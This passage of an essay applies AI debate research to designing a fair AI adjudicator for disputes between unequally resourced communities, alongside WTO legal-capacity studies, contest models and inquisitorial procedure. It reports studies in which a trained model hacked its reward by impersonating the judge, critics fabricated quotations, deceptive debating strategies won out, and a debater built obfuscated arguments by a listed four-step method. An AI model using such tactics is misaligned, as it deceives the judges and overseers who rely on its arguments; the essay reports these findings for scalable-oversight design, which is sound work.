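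Removing the rebuttals and keeping only the critic's opening statement made no measurable difference in these experiments. So Hillside may need to answer Harbour only once, and long exchanges may mostly add expense.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found a case where another round does help. They trained a model on hard mathematics problems, using a weaker model as the judge and its verdicts as the reward. When the trained model argued alone, it learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, it impersonated the judge or a critic in about 90% of its solutions. When a critic attacked each solution, the judge remained reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy on unseen problems was 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, compared with 77.3% for a model trained with the answer key.

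Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. The judge was still more reliable with a critic than without one, and it improved further when the solver could answer the critic. With that extra turn, the weakened judge supported nearly the same accuracy as the normal judge did with one critique. In preliminary runs, the normal judge showed no benefit from the extra turn. A weak adjudicator may therefore need more rounds than a strong one. But the extra turn went to the party that had spoken first, and both parties were the same model, so the experiment doesn't show whether an extra turn would help the weaker of two unequal advocates.

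Without a word limit, the critics in this study wrote longer and longer attacks and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer arguments. Limits of up to 150 words fixed that, although Kenton and colleagues warn that a short limit can keep a critic from explaining a subtle mistake. When arguing to the handicapped judge, critics invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question, and the judge often believed them.

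An adjudicator should therefore set equal word limits on replies, which would also stop Harbour from overwhelming Hillside with text. It should have a program check every quotation against the record, which is simple to do and prevents misquotation, one of the easiest ways for a reply to mislead.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI judges. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. Each human judge picked the statement that seemed true, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic.

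Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while judges who questioned a single consultant did not improve, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate judges' odds of being right went from about 0.7 to about 1.4, almost the doubling that Hillside needs. However, that compares a whole debate with no arguments at all. Hillside already has a brief before the adjudicator, so replies alone would probably add less. Judging by the percentages, only about 92 people judged these debates, so their true accuracy afterwards could be anywhere from roughly 47% to 68%, a range that includes the 50% expected from guessing.

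The AI judges' results were mixed. Without any added beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that just missed statistical significance. Three other commercial models did not change significantly. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Gemma's drop fits the idea, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) credits to a 2019 paper, that debate only helps judges above some minimum level of ability.

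The title of Carro and colleagues' study could mislead someone choosing an adjudicator. The commercial models had less to correct than the humans. They were right far more often both before and after debate, probably because they already had a lot of knowledge about the topics. Another part of the study should worry a designer. Carro and colleagues instructed the AI judges to hold a true or a false general belief, and when Claude Sonnet 4 started with the false one, it picked the true statement 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it. Gemini 2.5 Pro moved towards the truth, from 3.5% to 20.2%, but it was still wrong about four times in five. If the adjudicator starts with the belief that debts never keep anyone from leaving, Hillside's reply might not change that belief.

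These models may have kept their prejudices partly because their instructions included them. Prejudices that come from training might be easier or harder to change.

Using several copies of the same judge did not solve the problem either. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus after reading a debate, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels of identical models, a judge in the minority was more likely to give up a correct answer than a wrong one. In panels that mixed several models, a judge in the minority was more likely to give up a wrong answer, and the mixed panels with seven judges became more accurate after deliberating.

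### Debates between identical copies

Nearly all of these experiments have a model debate itself. Irving and colleagues propose this setup, Kenton and colleagues train one model in both roles, and Carro and colleagues use Claude Opus 4.5 on both sides. The usual measure of a judge's accuracy also assumes it. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) defines accuracy as how often the judge picks the right answer after a debate "between two identical copies of a debater". It separately measures which of two different debaters wins more often, which it calls the win rate.

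The practice makes sense for training AI systems, since a developer controls both debaters and can keep them equal. But it fixes the advocacy ratio at 1. If an experimenter ran the Harbour and Hillside dispute with the same advocate on both sides, with and without replies, Hillside's win rate would rise from 67% to 80% in the second, third and fifth rows of the table above, and the experimenter would report that replies work. In those rows, the real Hillside's chance goes to 50%, stays at 33% and rises to 67%, respectively.

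Some findings hint at what happens when the debaters differ. Reedi and colleagues had an AI model evolve prompts for debating strategies over twenty generations, keeping the ones that won most often. In one run, judges were more accurate when a higher-rated strategy debated itself than when a lower-rated one did. Strategies based on rational argument led for most of the paper's example run, but deceptive strategies overtook them in the last two generations. An advocate that learns to win is likely to learn both rational argument and deception. A judge who hears two equally deceptive debaters may still find the truth, but Hillside's modest advocate may have learned neither skill.

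*Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025) reports a debate tournament among four unequal models, judged by seven models in turn. Six judges ranked the debaters identically, with Mistral Large first and the much smaller Mistral 7B last. The seventh judge, Mistral 7B, could not distinguish between them. The tournament was meant to compare models, so it is useful there that the better model wins whoever is judging. An adjudicator with the same property would let Harbour win. However, the tournament counted wins, and a better model may also win because it is right more often.

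Engels and colleagues did vary the gap in a 2025 study, which Elasky and colleagues summarise. They compared debate with three other games in which one AI system oversees another, and rated the players as chess players are rated. At a given gap in rating, oversight succeeded more often in debate than in the other games. In all four games, it succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger. These results support using debate over the other methods, but they also suggest that debate will work worst where the gap is largest.

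A designer can test the question directly by running the swap test twice, once with single briefs and once with replies, and comparing the advocacy ratios. With 180 hearings in each version and ratios like Harbour and Hillside's, the comparison would have about a four-in-five chance of detecting a 2.2-fold change in the advocacy ratio. Detecting smaller changes would require more hearings. The experiment would take few resources, and it would provide better evidence of whether replies help Hillside than another study of identical debaters.

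### Arguments too long to check

The example of Harbour's 1,024 files implicitly assumes that Hillside has counted the files itself, because Hillside has to know which half is false each time Harbour splits a total in two. If Hillside hasn't counted them and Harbour has falsified one file, Hillside can only guess at each of the ten splits, and has a one in 1,024 chance of reaching the false file.

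*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a general form of this problem, which arose in debates between people about tricky physics questions. A dishonest debater could often construct what the paper calls an obfuscated argument, in which both debaters know the conclusion is wrong but neither knows where the fatal error is. The honest debater can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere.

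Their simplest illustration asks whether RSA-2048, an enormous number that nobody has factored, has any prime factors apart from itself. The honest debater cites a reliable test showing that it does. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that there are no factors below X and none above X. One of these claims is false, but a debater who could always say which one would be able to factor the number. The dishonest debater can also claim that the honest debater's proof contains a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, because the two arguments look so different, but they think the arguments from their physics debates would.

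They describe how to build such an argument.

1. Start with the answer you have to defend.
2. Find a smaller claim that is probably true if your answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong.
3. Make sure that the smaller claim is substantial enough to support your answer and sounds like something an honest debater would say.
4. Argue that the smaller claim is true and that your answer follows from it, then defend the smaller claim in the same way.

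After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough plausible falsehoods to support the wrong answer.

Harbour could do this with a statistical study concluding that the charge has never changed anyone's decision to leave. The study would rest on reasonable-sounding assumptions about things such as survey answers, wages elsewhere and family size. Suppose it has 1,000 steps, and a mistake in any of them would invalidate its conclusion. If there is one mistake and Hillside can check only 50 steps, Hillside has a 5% chance of finding it. The judge sees a long argument from Harbour and a vague complaint from Hillside. The judge would see much the same thing if the study were honest, since Hillside could still make the same vague complaint.

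An argument that fails only when many of its steps are wrong is much safer. If Harbour mislabelled 300 of the 1,024 files, Hillside would have a 97% chance of finding at least one false label by opening ten files at random. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can show that an argument is reliable only if the argument is small enough to search for flaws or robust enough that a few flaws don't matter. An adjudicator could apply this as a procedural rule, asking Harbour to restate its study so that the conclusion doesn't depend on every step, and giving the study less weight if Harbour can't.

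In the original problem, neither debater can find the flaw. The problem arises more easily with unequal advocates, because it is enough that Hillside lacks the resources to find the flaw, even if Harbour's advocate may know about it. A designer could catch some of these flaws by having a copy of Harbour's own advocate attack Harbour's brief, which the swap test already requires.

Two theoretical proposals deal with the computing power that the honest side needs. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras object that the original theory assumed an honest debater could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, which no real debater could do. In doubly-efficient debate, the honest side needs only a polynomial amount of computation, which grows at a manageable rate with the size of the problem, and a dishonest side gains no advantage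 from using exponentially more.

This guarantee protects an honest Hillside only if it can carry out its whole argument once and the adjudicator can check each step. Harbour's extra computing power then gives it no advantage, because the adjudicator can check any step Harbour challenges and find it sound. But even a polynomial amount of computation may be too much for a small community. A calculation that takes a week on Harbour's machines may take Hillside twenty years.

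Prover-estimator debate, a 2025 protocol, addresses the problem of obfuscated arguments. According to AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, earlier protocols that break a problem into smaller ones let a dishonest debater, with little computation, force an honest opponent to solve a very hard problem. In the new protocol, one side, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The estimator only has to give probabilities that the prover can't show to be wrong, and doesn't have to find the flaw. Under certain assumptions, mainly that the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny differences in those probabilities, an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as its opponent.

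Doubly-efficient debate allows a huge gap in computing power between the two sides but requires an argument short enough for Hillside to work through. Prover-estimator debate handles longer arguments but assumes that the gap is small. Neither guarantee covers a case in which Harbour has a thousand times more computing power and makes an argument too long for Hillside to work through. The adjudicator would then have to limit the argument's length, give Hillside more computing power, or do the checking itself.

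Barnes and Christiano's other repairs are more immediately useful. One addresses ambiguity, which lets a debater use a word loosely at first and later give it whatever meaning is convenient. They save a copy of the debater whenever it makes a statement. The opponent can later ask that copy, which has no record of the argument that followed, what the statement meant. This is easy with an AI advocate but impossible with a human barrister. Hillside could ask a saved copy of Harbour's advocate whether "prevent" covers a debt that takes forty years to repay, and show the adjudicator the answer if it differs from what Harbour is arguing now.

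### Disputes with and without a right answer

Most debate experiments use questions with an answer key, such as a mathematics problem or a program that either works or doesn't. Some questions in the dispute between Harbour and Hillside are similar. For example, how much each leaver paid and whether a quoted sentence appears in the founding documents can both be checked against the records.

Even on questions of fact, how easily a reply succeeds depends on what the other side has claimed. If Harbour says that the charge has never kept anyone from leaving, Hillside can refute it with one witness, the woman who stayed for eleven years. If Harbour says that the charge rarely keeps people from leaving, one witness proves little, even if the claim is false. A skilled advocate, like the one Harbour is paying for, knows this and makes the second claim.

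Neither side needs to lie when arguing over whether a debt "prevents" someone from leaving, so even if lies are harder to defend than to refute, that would give the judge little help. Irving and colleagues also point out that a debate follows a single line of argument to its end, while many judgments require weighing several. The meaning of a shared rule depends on its wording, its purpose, earlier rulings and the effects on people who leave, so Hillside may be right overall even if it loses the argument about wording. Irving and colleagues suggest letting one side summarise all the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary, but they aren't sure that this works in general. Kenton and colleagues expect that an AI judge will find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from reasoning that only sounds plausible when a question has no objective answer.

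Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, ran debates on 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion that have no agreed answers. Four models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, all debated one another, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as judge. The researchers could measure what swayed the judge, but not whether it was right.

When the debaters took turns, the one who spoke second had a significant advantage, because it could answer its opponent's latest argument while its own last argument went unanswered. Giving Hillside the last word would therefore help offset the gap between advocates, but the size of the benefit would depend on the judge, and Hillside would get it whether or not it had the better case. Simultaneous replies are a more neutral default. In each round, each side writes without seeing the other's new text, and the adjudicator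 then receives the two texts in both orders.

The debaters were also more persuasive when they argued for positions they already favoured. Carro and colleagues had identified these positions by asking each model the same question several times and in different words. But when another model compared the written arguments side by side, it gave higher ratings to those that went against the debater's own view, particularly for clarity and relevance. So a reply can be rated higher for quality and still be less likely to win.

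This may affect which advocate Hillside should choose. If most available models think that a debt doesn't keep anyone from leaving, Hillside's advocate will be arguing against its own opinion in both its brief and its reply, and further rounds won't change that. Before choosing, Hillside can ask a dozen models the question in different wordings, which costs almost nothing. It may do better with a slightly weaker model that agrees with its position.

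## Giving each community a comparable advocate

Even with replies, Harbour still has the better advocate. A more direct remedy is to give Hillside an equally good advocate or to limit Harbour's. Legal aid similarly provides lawyers for tenants and defendants, but their cases are rarely about rules that both sides will have to live under. The nearest human example is the World Trade Organization (WTO), where states with very different resources bring disputes over shared trade rules to one tribunal.

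### Rich and poor states at the WTO

Any WTO member can complain that another has broken the rules. If talks fail, a panel rules on the complaint, and the accused state cannot block the case. The system also had a working appeal stage until December 2019, when the United States' refusal to approve new members of the appeals body left it unable to sit.

Guzman and Simmons (2005), in *Power Plays and Capacity Constraints*, examined the 324 complaints that states filed from 1995 to 2004. Developing countries brought 38% of the cases and settled about as often as rich countries did. Both groups won about 90% of the cases they brought that a panel decided. But win rates cover only the disputes that states bring, and a state with few lawyers may bring only its strongest cases.

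In Guzman and Simmons's model, a state files a complaint if the expected gain exceeds the political harm, such as retaliation, plus the burden of the work of bringing the case. They divide this burden by the state's resources, because a poor state has to take some of its few trade officials away from other business. The same case therefore burdens a poor state more than a rich one.

Nobody can count the complaints that states decided not to file, so Guzman and Simmons looked at whom each state chose to accuse. Poor states would avoid powerful opponents if they feared retaliation, but if they were short of lawyers, they would save them for cases against the largest markets, where winning is worth most. The records fit a shortage of lawyers and did not support fear of retaliation. Twelve countries had filed exactly one complaint, and ten of those complaints were against the United States, the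 European Community or a close neighbour. Among the world's least developed countries, only Bangladesh had taken part in a dispute, when it complained about Indian duties on its batteries.

Guzman and Simmons concede that fear could still reduce the number of complaints without changing their targets. Bown (2005) studied which affected countries joined challenges to trade barriers between 1995 and 2000, and found that participation depended partly on a country's power to retaliate, its legal capacity (the staff, money and experience it can put into a case) and the value of its exports at stake.

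Legal capacity is hard to measure. Busch, Reinhardt and Shaffer (2009), in *Does legal capacity matter?*, surveyed WTO members about their staff, organisation and experience to build an index of it. The usual stand-ins, such as income per head or the number of delegates in Geneva, did not correlate strongly with the index, which weakens earlier studies that relied on them, including some of Guzman and Simmons's checks. Marc Busch reported in *Legal Capacity and Dispute Settlement* (2007) that 88% of the delegations attributed the largest members' advantage to legal capacity, while 48% mentioned market power. These figures reflect the opinions of people who do the work.

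Legal capacity also seems to help before any dispute starts. Busch, Reinhardt and Shaffer (2008) used the index in a companion study of 1,321 investigations that could lead to extra duties on imports sold too cheaply. Countries with more legal capacity were more likely to challenge such cases at the WTO, and foreign industries were less likely to accuse those countries' firms. Harbour might similarly impose the harshest charges on people who move to communities that can't contest them. Nobody would see this in the adjudicator's rulings, because those communities would never bring a case.

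### The Advisory Centre on WTO Law

The WTO's members have tried to narrow the gap through the Advisory Centre on WTO Law (ACWL), a separate organisation that began providing poorer countries with specialist lawyers in 2001. According to ACWL's *Members*, 46 developing countries have joined, and 43 of the least developed countries can use the centre without joining. Rich countries may join too, but the centre does no work for them.

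ACWL's *Fees* lists hourly rates of 40 Swiss francs for the least developed countries and 162, 243 or 324 francs for other developing countries, depending on their category. A time budget limits the hours the centre may charge for each step of a case, so a government can work out the maximum bill before it files. General legal advice is free to developing members and the least developed countries. This includes opinions on measures a country is still considering, which can prevent a dispute. The centre has also cut its joining fee from 162,000 to 86,000 francs for its middle category and from 81,000 to 43,000 francs for the lowest-paying one. In the same decision, it increased its contribution to the cost of outside experts such as scientists.

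Bown and McCulloch (2010), in *Developing countries, dispute settlement, and the Advisory Centre on WTO Law*, studied how developing countries use the WTO dispute system to enforce their access to foreign markets. They found signs that the centre may help in at least three ways, as countries brought more complaints on their own, took each case further, and started disputes over smaller amounts of trade. These are signs of cheaper litigation, which one would expect if a shortage of lawyers had been holding countries back. They don't show that the centre's clients argue better in hearings. Complainants already win nine in ten panel rulings, so a study of win rates would probably miss any such improvement.

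The centre gives the poorer side competent help without restricting the richer side. Such help might first benefit Hillside by getting its case heard at all. It would do less about Harbour's four-to-one advantage in the hearing. Human help is also expensive. Planners at UNCITRAL, the United Nations' trade law commission, estimated that a similar centre for disputes between investors and states would cost about $4.87 million a year to run. An AI advocate should cost much less per case, so a framework of communities might be able to aim for equal as well as competent help.

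### Equal in what respect

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes gaps in the availability, quality and quantity of AI agents. A framework could address availability by supplying a public advocate to any community that wants one, quality by requiring both communities to use the same model, or quantity by giving them equal computing budgets.

Availability is whether a community can get a working agent. Sharp and colleagues point out that a useful agent requires software around the model and people who know how to deploy it, as well as access to the model itself. If the framework gave Hillside access to the model that Harbour uses, Hillside might still have only a chatbot while Harbour had a finished advocate. A public advocate that came ready to read the record and file briefs on time would deal with this problem.

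An agent's quality includes its basic intelligence, speed, reliability, tools and disposition, such as how aggressively it bargains. Giving both communities the same model would equalise basic intelligence, but it wouldn't give Hillside access to a private database that Harbour's copy can search.

Quantity is the number of agents a community can run at once. Harbour might have a thousand copies of the model working on its brief. Sharp and colleagues cite research in which adding agents improved results, especially on harder tasks. They also cite research in which the gains shrank sharply because similar agents produced similar work, while varied teams kept improving for longer. So extra copies would probably help Harbour less if both communities had to use the same model than if it could combine ten different models. Equal computing budgets would remove the advantage in numbers if somebody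 could check what each side had used.

Sharp and colleagues call one proposal "universal basic agency". It treats access to AI agents as what Rawls called a primary good, something people need whatever their aims and can claim as a matter of justice. The agents would have to be effective, but other people could still own better ones or more of them. A public advocate on this model would resemble the ACWL. Sharp and colleagues also warn that a single government provider could weaken competition, and that caps on the power of agents could hold back innovation. The worry about caps seems less serious for a tribunal, since limiting what Harbour may use in a hearing does not restrict how it uses its computers outside it.

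### Why equal access may not suffice

If both communities can buy the same advocate at the same price, Harbour may still buy more of it. The economist Gordon Tullock's model of a contest, which he used to study lobbying, shows when that will happen. In its simplest form, each side's chance of winning is its share of all the effort that the sides put in. Here Hillside's effort counts double, because it has the better case:

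odds that Hillside wins = 2 × (Hillside's argument ÷ Harbour's argument)

A unit of argument is anything that influences the adjudicator, such as another search through the founding documents or another draft. Suppose winning is worth 900 credits to each community. A unit costs Harbour 1 credit and Hillside 4, because Hillside has less experience, weaker tools and no staff to spare. Guzman and Simmons similarly assume that the same case costs a poor state more than a rich one.

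A community will keep buying argument until a little more would cost as much as it is worth. If p is the probability that Hillside wins, 1% more argument raises either side's odds by 1% and its chance of winning by about p × (1 − p) percentage points. With p at 1/3, that is 0.22 of a percentage point. If each side has 900 credits at stake, that gain is worth 2 credits. A side already spending 200 credits would pay 2 credits for 1% more argument, so each side stops at 200. In general, each side spends p × (1 − p) times its stake. This factor is the same for both sides, so they spend in proportion to their stakes.

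With equal stakes, Harbour and Hillside therefore spend the same amount of money, but Harbour buys 200 units of advocacy and Hillside buys 50. The earlier advocacy ratio of 4 thus comes from Hillside's higher cost per unit. Hillside's odds of winning are 2 × 50/200, or one to two, so it wins 1 time in 3. If the framework brings Hillside's cost down to Harbour's, both buy 200 units, the odds return to two to one, and Hillside wins 2 times in 3.

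Equal costs don't achieve this if Harbour has more at stake. Suppose the ruling will govern so many of Harbour's future cases that winning is worth 1,800 credits to it, and Harbour therefore spends twice as much as Hillside. If argument costs Hillside four times as much, Harbour buys eight times as much of it, so Hillside's odds are 2/8 and it wins 1 time in 5. With equal costs, Harbour buys twice as much, the odds are 2/2, and Hillside wins 1 time in 2. Giving Hillside the same advocate at the same price more than doubles its chance of winning, but it still wins less often than its case deserves.

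It would help if the adjudicator's first ruling on a contested question applied only to the parties, because Harbour would then have less reason to outspend Hillside.

The formula assumes that the odds rise in proportion to argument, which may overstate the value of Harbour's thousandth draft. If quadrupling the argument only doubled the odds, Hillside would win half the time even if argument cost it four times as much as Harbour. With equal costs and a double stake for Harbour, Hillside would win about 59% of the time instead of the 50% the formula predicts. A designer can test which assumption is closer by running hearings between two copies of one model, one with four times the computing budget, with each copy arguing both sides of the case. An advocacy ratio near 4 would support the formula, and one near 2 would support the milder version.

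### How large a free advocate must be

A free public advocate in effect gives a community some units of argument, but a small gift can leave its chance of winning unchanged. In the earlier case with equal stakes, Hillside buys 50 units and Harbour buys 200. If the framework gives each community 40 units, Hillside still wants 50 in total, so it buys only 10, and Harbour still wants 200, so it buys 160. Both save money, but Hillside still wins 1 time in 3.

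The gift matters once it exceeds what Hillside would have bought for itself. With 100 free units each, Hillside buys nothing more, Harbour buys enough to reach about 224, and Hillside wins 47% of the time. Hillside's chance of winning returns to 2 in 3 only when the gift reaches 200 units, the amount Harbour would have wanted anyway. If Harbour's stake is double, the gift has to reach 400.

This result depends on Hillside being able to spend 200 credits of its own. A community that couldn't raise the money would gain from even a small gift, as some of the ACWL's clients probably do. But the result is a reason to doubt that a modest public advocate would do much for a community that already has a decent advocate. It is also a reason to base the public advocate's size on what the richest communities use.

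### Limits on what each side may submit

The framework could also limit how much each side can argue. In the contest model, if Hillside's costs stayed four times higher, a cap of 200 units per side would help it only by cancelling the effect of Harbour's larger stake. If the two sides' costs were also equal, the cap would fully restore Hillside's chance.

| Rule | Hillside wins, equal stakes | Hillside wins, Harbour's stake double |
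|---|---|---|
| No rule | 33% | 20% |
| Equal costs | 67% | 50% |
| Cap of 200 units | 33% | 33% |
| Equal costs and the cap | 67% | 67% |

A low enough cap would work even if costs were unequal. At 50 units, Hillside could afford as much as Harbour was allowed, and would win 2 times in 3 whichever stake Harbour had. But with the larger stake, Harbour would have bought 288 units without the cap. The adjudicator would therefore decide with about a third as much argument, and a search that might have found a genuine clause in the founding documents would not happen.

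Nobody can count units of argument in practice, so a cap has to apply to something visible. A cap on spending would be easy to evade, since Harbour owns its computers and pays its staff anyway. It would also target the wrong thing if costs differ, because Harbour and Hillside already spend 200 credits each in the case with equal stakes.

Length is much easier to check. The best evidence on what limiting it might do comes from experiments on people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI models and human experts tried to change people's minds about British policy in written conversations. The experts included 56 competitive debaters, all at least semifinalists in major international tournaments, who researched the issues in advance and earned bonuses for doing well. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to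 100 before and after the conversation. AI moved their ratings 6.0 points further than the debaters did.

Forty-three of the debaters then returned for about eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims, but were not significantly more persuasive, and AI still led by 4.1 points.

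In the same study, Hackenburg and colleagues also tested a version of the AI limited to the debaters' pace. Its messages averaged 55 words and took 92 seconds to arrive, instead of 294 words in under a second. Its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a 95% range from 1.7 behind to 1.6 ahead. The number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive they were. The number of accurate claims alone accounted for 75%. Participants' sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to whether the partner had.

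So most of the AI's edge over experts seems to have come from delivering more information faster, and a rule about length and pace removed it. This may not apply to an adjudicator, because the participants were members of the public who heard one persuader with no opponent. Suttle and Lillis's experiment also showed that AI judges don't all reward quantity.

That experiment also shows that a word limit isn't enough, since the stronger advocates kept their lead although every argument had to be short. Harbour can still spend a month choosing the best 2,000 words. Hackenburg and colleagues were able to limit time as well as length because the AI had to respond to what someone had just written. An adjudicator could do the same for replies by giving each advocate the other side's brief at the same moment, with one hour and a fixed amount of computing on the adjudicator's own machines to answer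 it. No similar limit works for the opening briefs, because Harbour can prepare them years ahead.

Limiting the number of factual claims in a brief might work better than limiting words, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasion was more closely tied to the number of claims than to length. They used software to extract each claim and check it against web sources, so counting claims is feasible, and the adjudicator could strike out false ones at the same stage. With a limit of twenty, Harbour would have to choose its best facts, and Hillside would have twenty claims to check instead of four hundred.

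Courts and regulators already face a related problem, because everyone can now produce long submissions. *The “Inequality of Arms” Problem* (Etherington, 2026) describes an imbalance between the parties and the regulator, who must read everything a chatbot can write in minutes. Etherington suggests page limits, templates, and giving polish less weight as a sign of reliability. She also says that regulators need not answer every point. An AI adjudicator can read faster than a regulator, but templates would still help Hillside. If the form asks each side how many people left, what they paid and who stayed because of the charge, a modest advocate is less likely to forget an important question.

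A limit on the length of filings has to cover everyone who supports a side. If each community may file 2,000 words, ten communities that fund their schools as Harbour does can file 20,000. The framework could make supporters share one allowance and let them file separately only if they had new facts. A limit on the number of cases would address a different tactic, searching for a test case with convenient facts. Harbour might be allowed to bring only two disputes a year on the same rule. Complaints from people who want to leave their community should be exempt, or the limit would become a barrier to leaving.

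### Help from outside the hearing

Limiting the advocates gives communities a reason to do the work elsewhere. Only governments can start a WTO dispute, but companies that stand to gain often help them. *Litigation for Sale* describes firms that contribute fact-finding, research and legal work to a government's case. Their help saves the government money and is also evidence that the case is strong and valuable, since firms are more likely to pay for such cases.

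Harbour's schools, which depend on the charge for funding, could likewise commission a study of people who left and give it to Harbour's advocate, which would still be within the computing budget the rules allow. Even Hackenburg and colleagues had to disable copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of their human conversations, which lasted about a quarter of an hour, and an adjudicator can't supervise years of preparation. But it can require each side to disclose who paid for its evidence and to hand over the underlying data, which would at least let Hillside's advocate work with the same material.

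Banning outside help would be a mistake, because Hillside may need it more than Harbour does. Charities or other communities might pay for Hillside's research, much as donors helped Steel and Morris. The framework could instead match outside contributions. If Harbour's schools paid for a study, Hillside would receive the same amount to answer it. This would reduce the reward for topping up, but it depends on honest reporting and could become expensive.

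### Evidence that no model can supply

Even with identical advocates, equal computing and no outside help, Harbour and Hillside could bring very different evidence. Harbour would still hold the archive on leavers, and the woman who stayed for eleven years might talk only to someone she trusts. A better model can organise the evidence but can't create what Hillside doesn't have. The ACWL's larger contribution to the cost of experts reflects the same problem, since a good trade lawyer can't determine whether a food additive is dangerous.

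Access to the other side's records would help more than a better model. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* how websites block or slow down AI agents, often in secret, even when an agent acts for a person who is entitled to the information. They propose that anyone who may use a service should ordinarily be able to send an agent to use it, and that restrictions should address a concrete harm by the least restrictive means. Harbour might agree to open its archive to Hillside, then limit Hillside's agent to two files an hour to protect privacy, while Harbour's own advocate searches the whole archive in a second. A rule like theirs would require Harbour to explain why a less severe precaution, such as removing names, wouldn't be enough.

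Finding out who stayed because of the debt is harder, since no archive lists people who considered leaving and gave up. Hillside would have to survey Harbour's residents, but Harbour controls who may visit them, even if both communities have equal advocates.

### An advocate supplied by someone else

Hillside also has to be able to trust its advocate. Pattison and colleagues expect agents to give ordinary people the kind of help that mainly the wealthy now get from lawyers, consultants and others. But they call keeping agents reliably aligned with their users' interests a central technical and institutional challenge. This is harder when a third party pays for the agent. If large communities provide most of the framework's budget, a public advocate that regularly beats them might lose funding.

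Hackenburg and colleagues warn that when both sides of a contest have the best AI, power may pass to its developers, who can decide which positions their models will argue for. A model's refusal to argue for one side would be obvious, but it would be much harder to notice if the model argued that side slightly less well. This may happen unintentionally, since Carro and colleagues found that AI debaters were more persuasive when defending positions they already favoured.

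Requiring both communities to use the same model makes this problem worse. If the shared model is biased towards Harbour's position, Hillside's case will look weaker than it is, and a swap test won't detect the bias because the two advocates are identical. A designer can check for this bias by holding hearings between two copies of one model, then between two copies of a similarly strong model from a different developer. If Hillside wins 67% of the time with the first model and 45% with the second, at least one of the models probably favours a side.

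If one company's model argues for both sides, the company could also see both sides' drafts. The rules would need to forbid the copies from sharing information and keep the company from changing the model during a case. Dependence adds to the risk. Sharp and colleagues note that people with fewer alternatives rely more heavily on their agents and suffer more when the service gets worse. Harbour could switch suppliers in a week, while Hillside might have nobody left who knows how to argue a case without the public advocate.

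It would be safer for the framework to pay for Hillside's advocate and let Hillside choose it from several suppliers, with a computing allowance that matches Harbour's. The communities would then have comparable advocates from different sources, and the swap test would work again. But Hillside may choose badly. Most people in Anthropic's marketplace did not notice that a weaker model was bargaining for them, and a small community would find it at least as hard to compare advocates from their briefs. An independent tester could publish each advocate's swap test results, with separate results for cases about leaving, so that Hillside can see which models argue its side well.

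## Having the adjudicator investigate for itself

Comparable advocates cost money, and somebody has to test them and keep Harbour from adding to its own advocate. The adjudicator could instead rely less on the advocates by searching the founding documents itself, asking for Harbour's archive, and questioning people whom neither side has called. What it found would not depend on which community had the better advocate.

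Some human judges already find the facts and arguments themselves. Lawyers call this procedure inquisitorial, as opposed to adversarial procedure, in which the parties find the facts and arguments and the judge chooses between them.

### How German judges take evidence

In a criminal trial in Germany and much of continental Europe, witnesses belong to the court, not to either side, as Damaska explains in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* (1975). Before the trial, the judge receives a file summarising what each witness knows. The witness first tells the story in his own words, then the judge asks most of the questions, and the lawyers may then add a few. A lawyer who rehearsed a witness beforehand would come close to committing a crime. The German code has allowed lawyers to cross-examine since 1877, but when Damaska wrote, nobody used the provision.

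In German civil cases, the parties decide which facts and evidence to bring, but the judge is responsible for the law, a principle known as *iura novit curia* ("the court knows the law"). A plaintiff has to tell the court what happened but need not name the right statute, because the court must apply it even if both lawyers have missed it. If the court wants to rely on a legal point that a party has plainly overlooked, it has to raise the point first and let the parties respond.

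The maxim would help with the clause that only Harbour's advocate could find. An adjudicator with a duty to search the founding documents would give that clause proper weight whoever found it, and would do the same for a clause that Hillside's advocate had missed. But the maxim covers only law, and no court can know about the woman who stayed in Harbour for eleven years unless somebody tells it.

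English and American courts differ from continental ones less than the labels "adversarial" and "inquisitorial" suggest. Cavallini and Cirillo (2025) think it is a fundamental mistake to attribute the difference to inquisitorial fact-gathering. They point to narrower matters, such as what the parties do before trial and how involved the judge is in the case. According to Van Rhee, English judges now actively manage civil cases too, but mainly the procedure, while many continental judges are also active on the substance.

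It is uncertain how much an active judge helps the weaker party. A judge's help may explain why the offer of a lawyer made no clear difference in the unemployment appeals, but it was not enough in the complex case of Steel and Morris.

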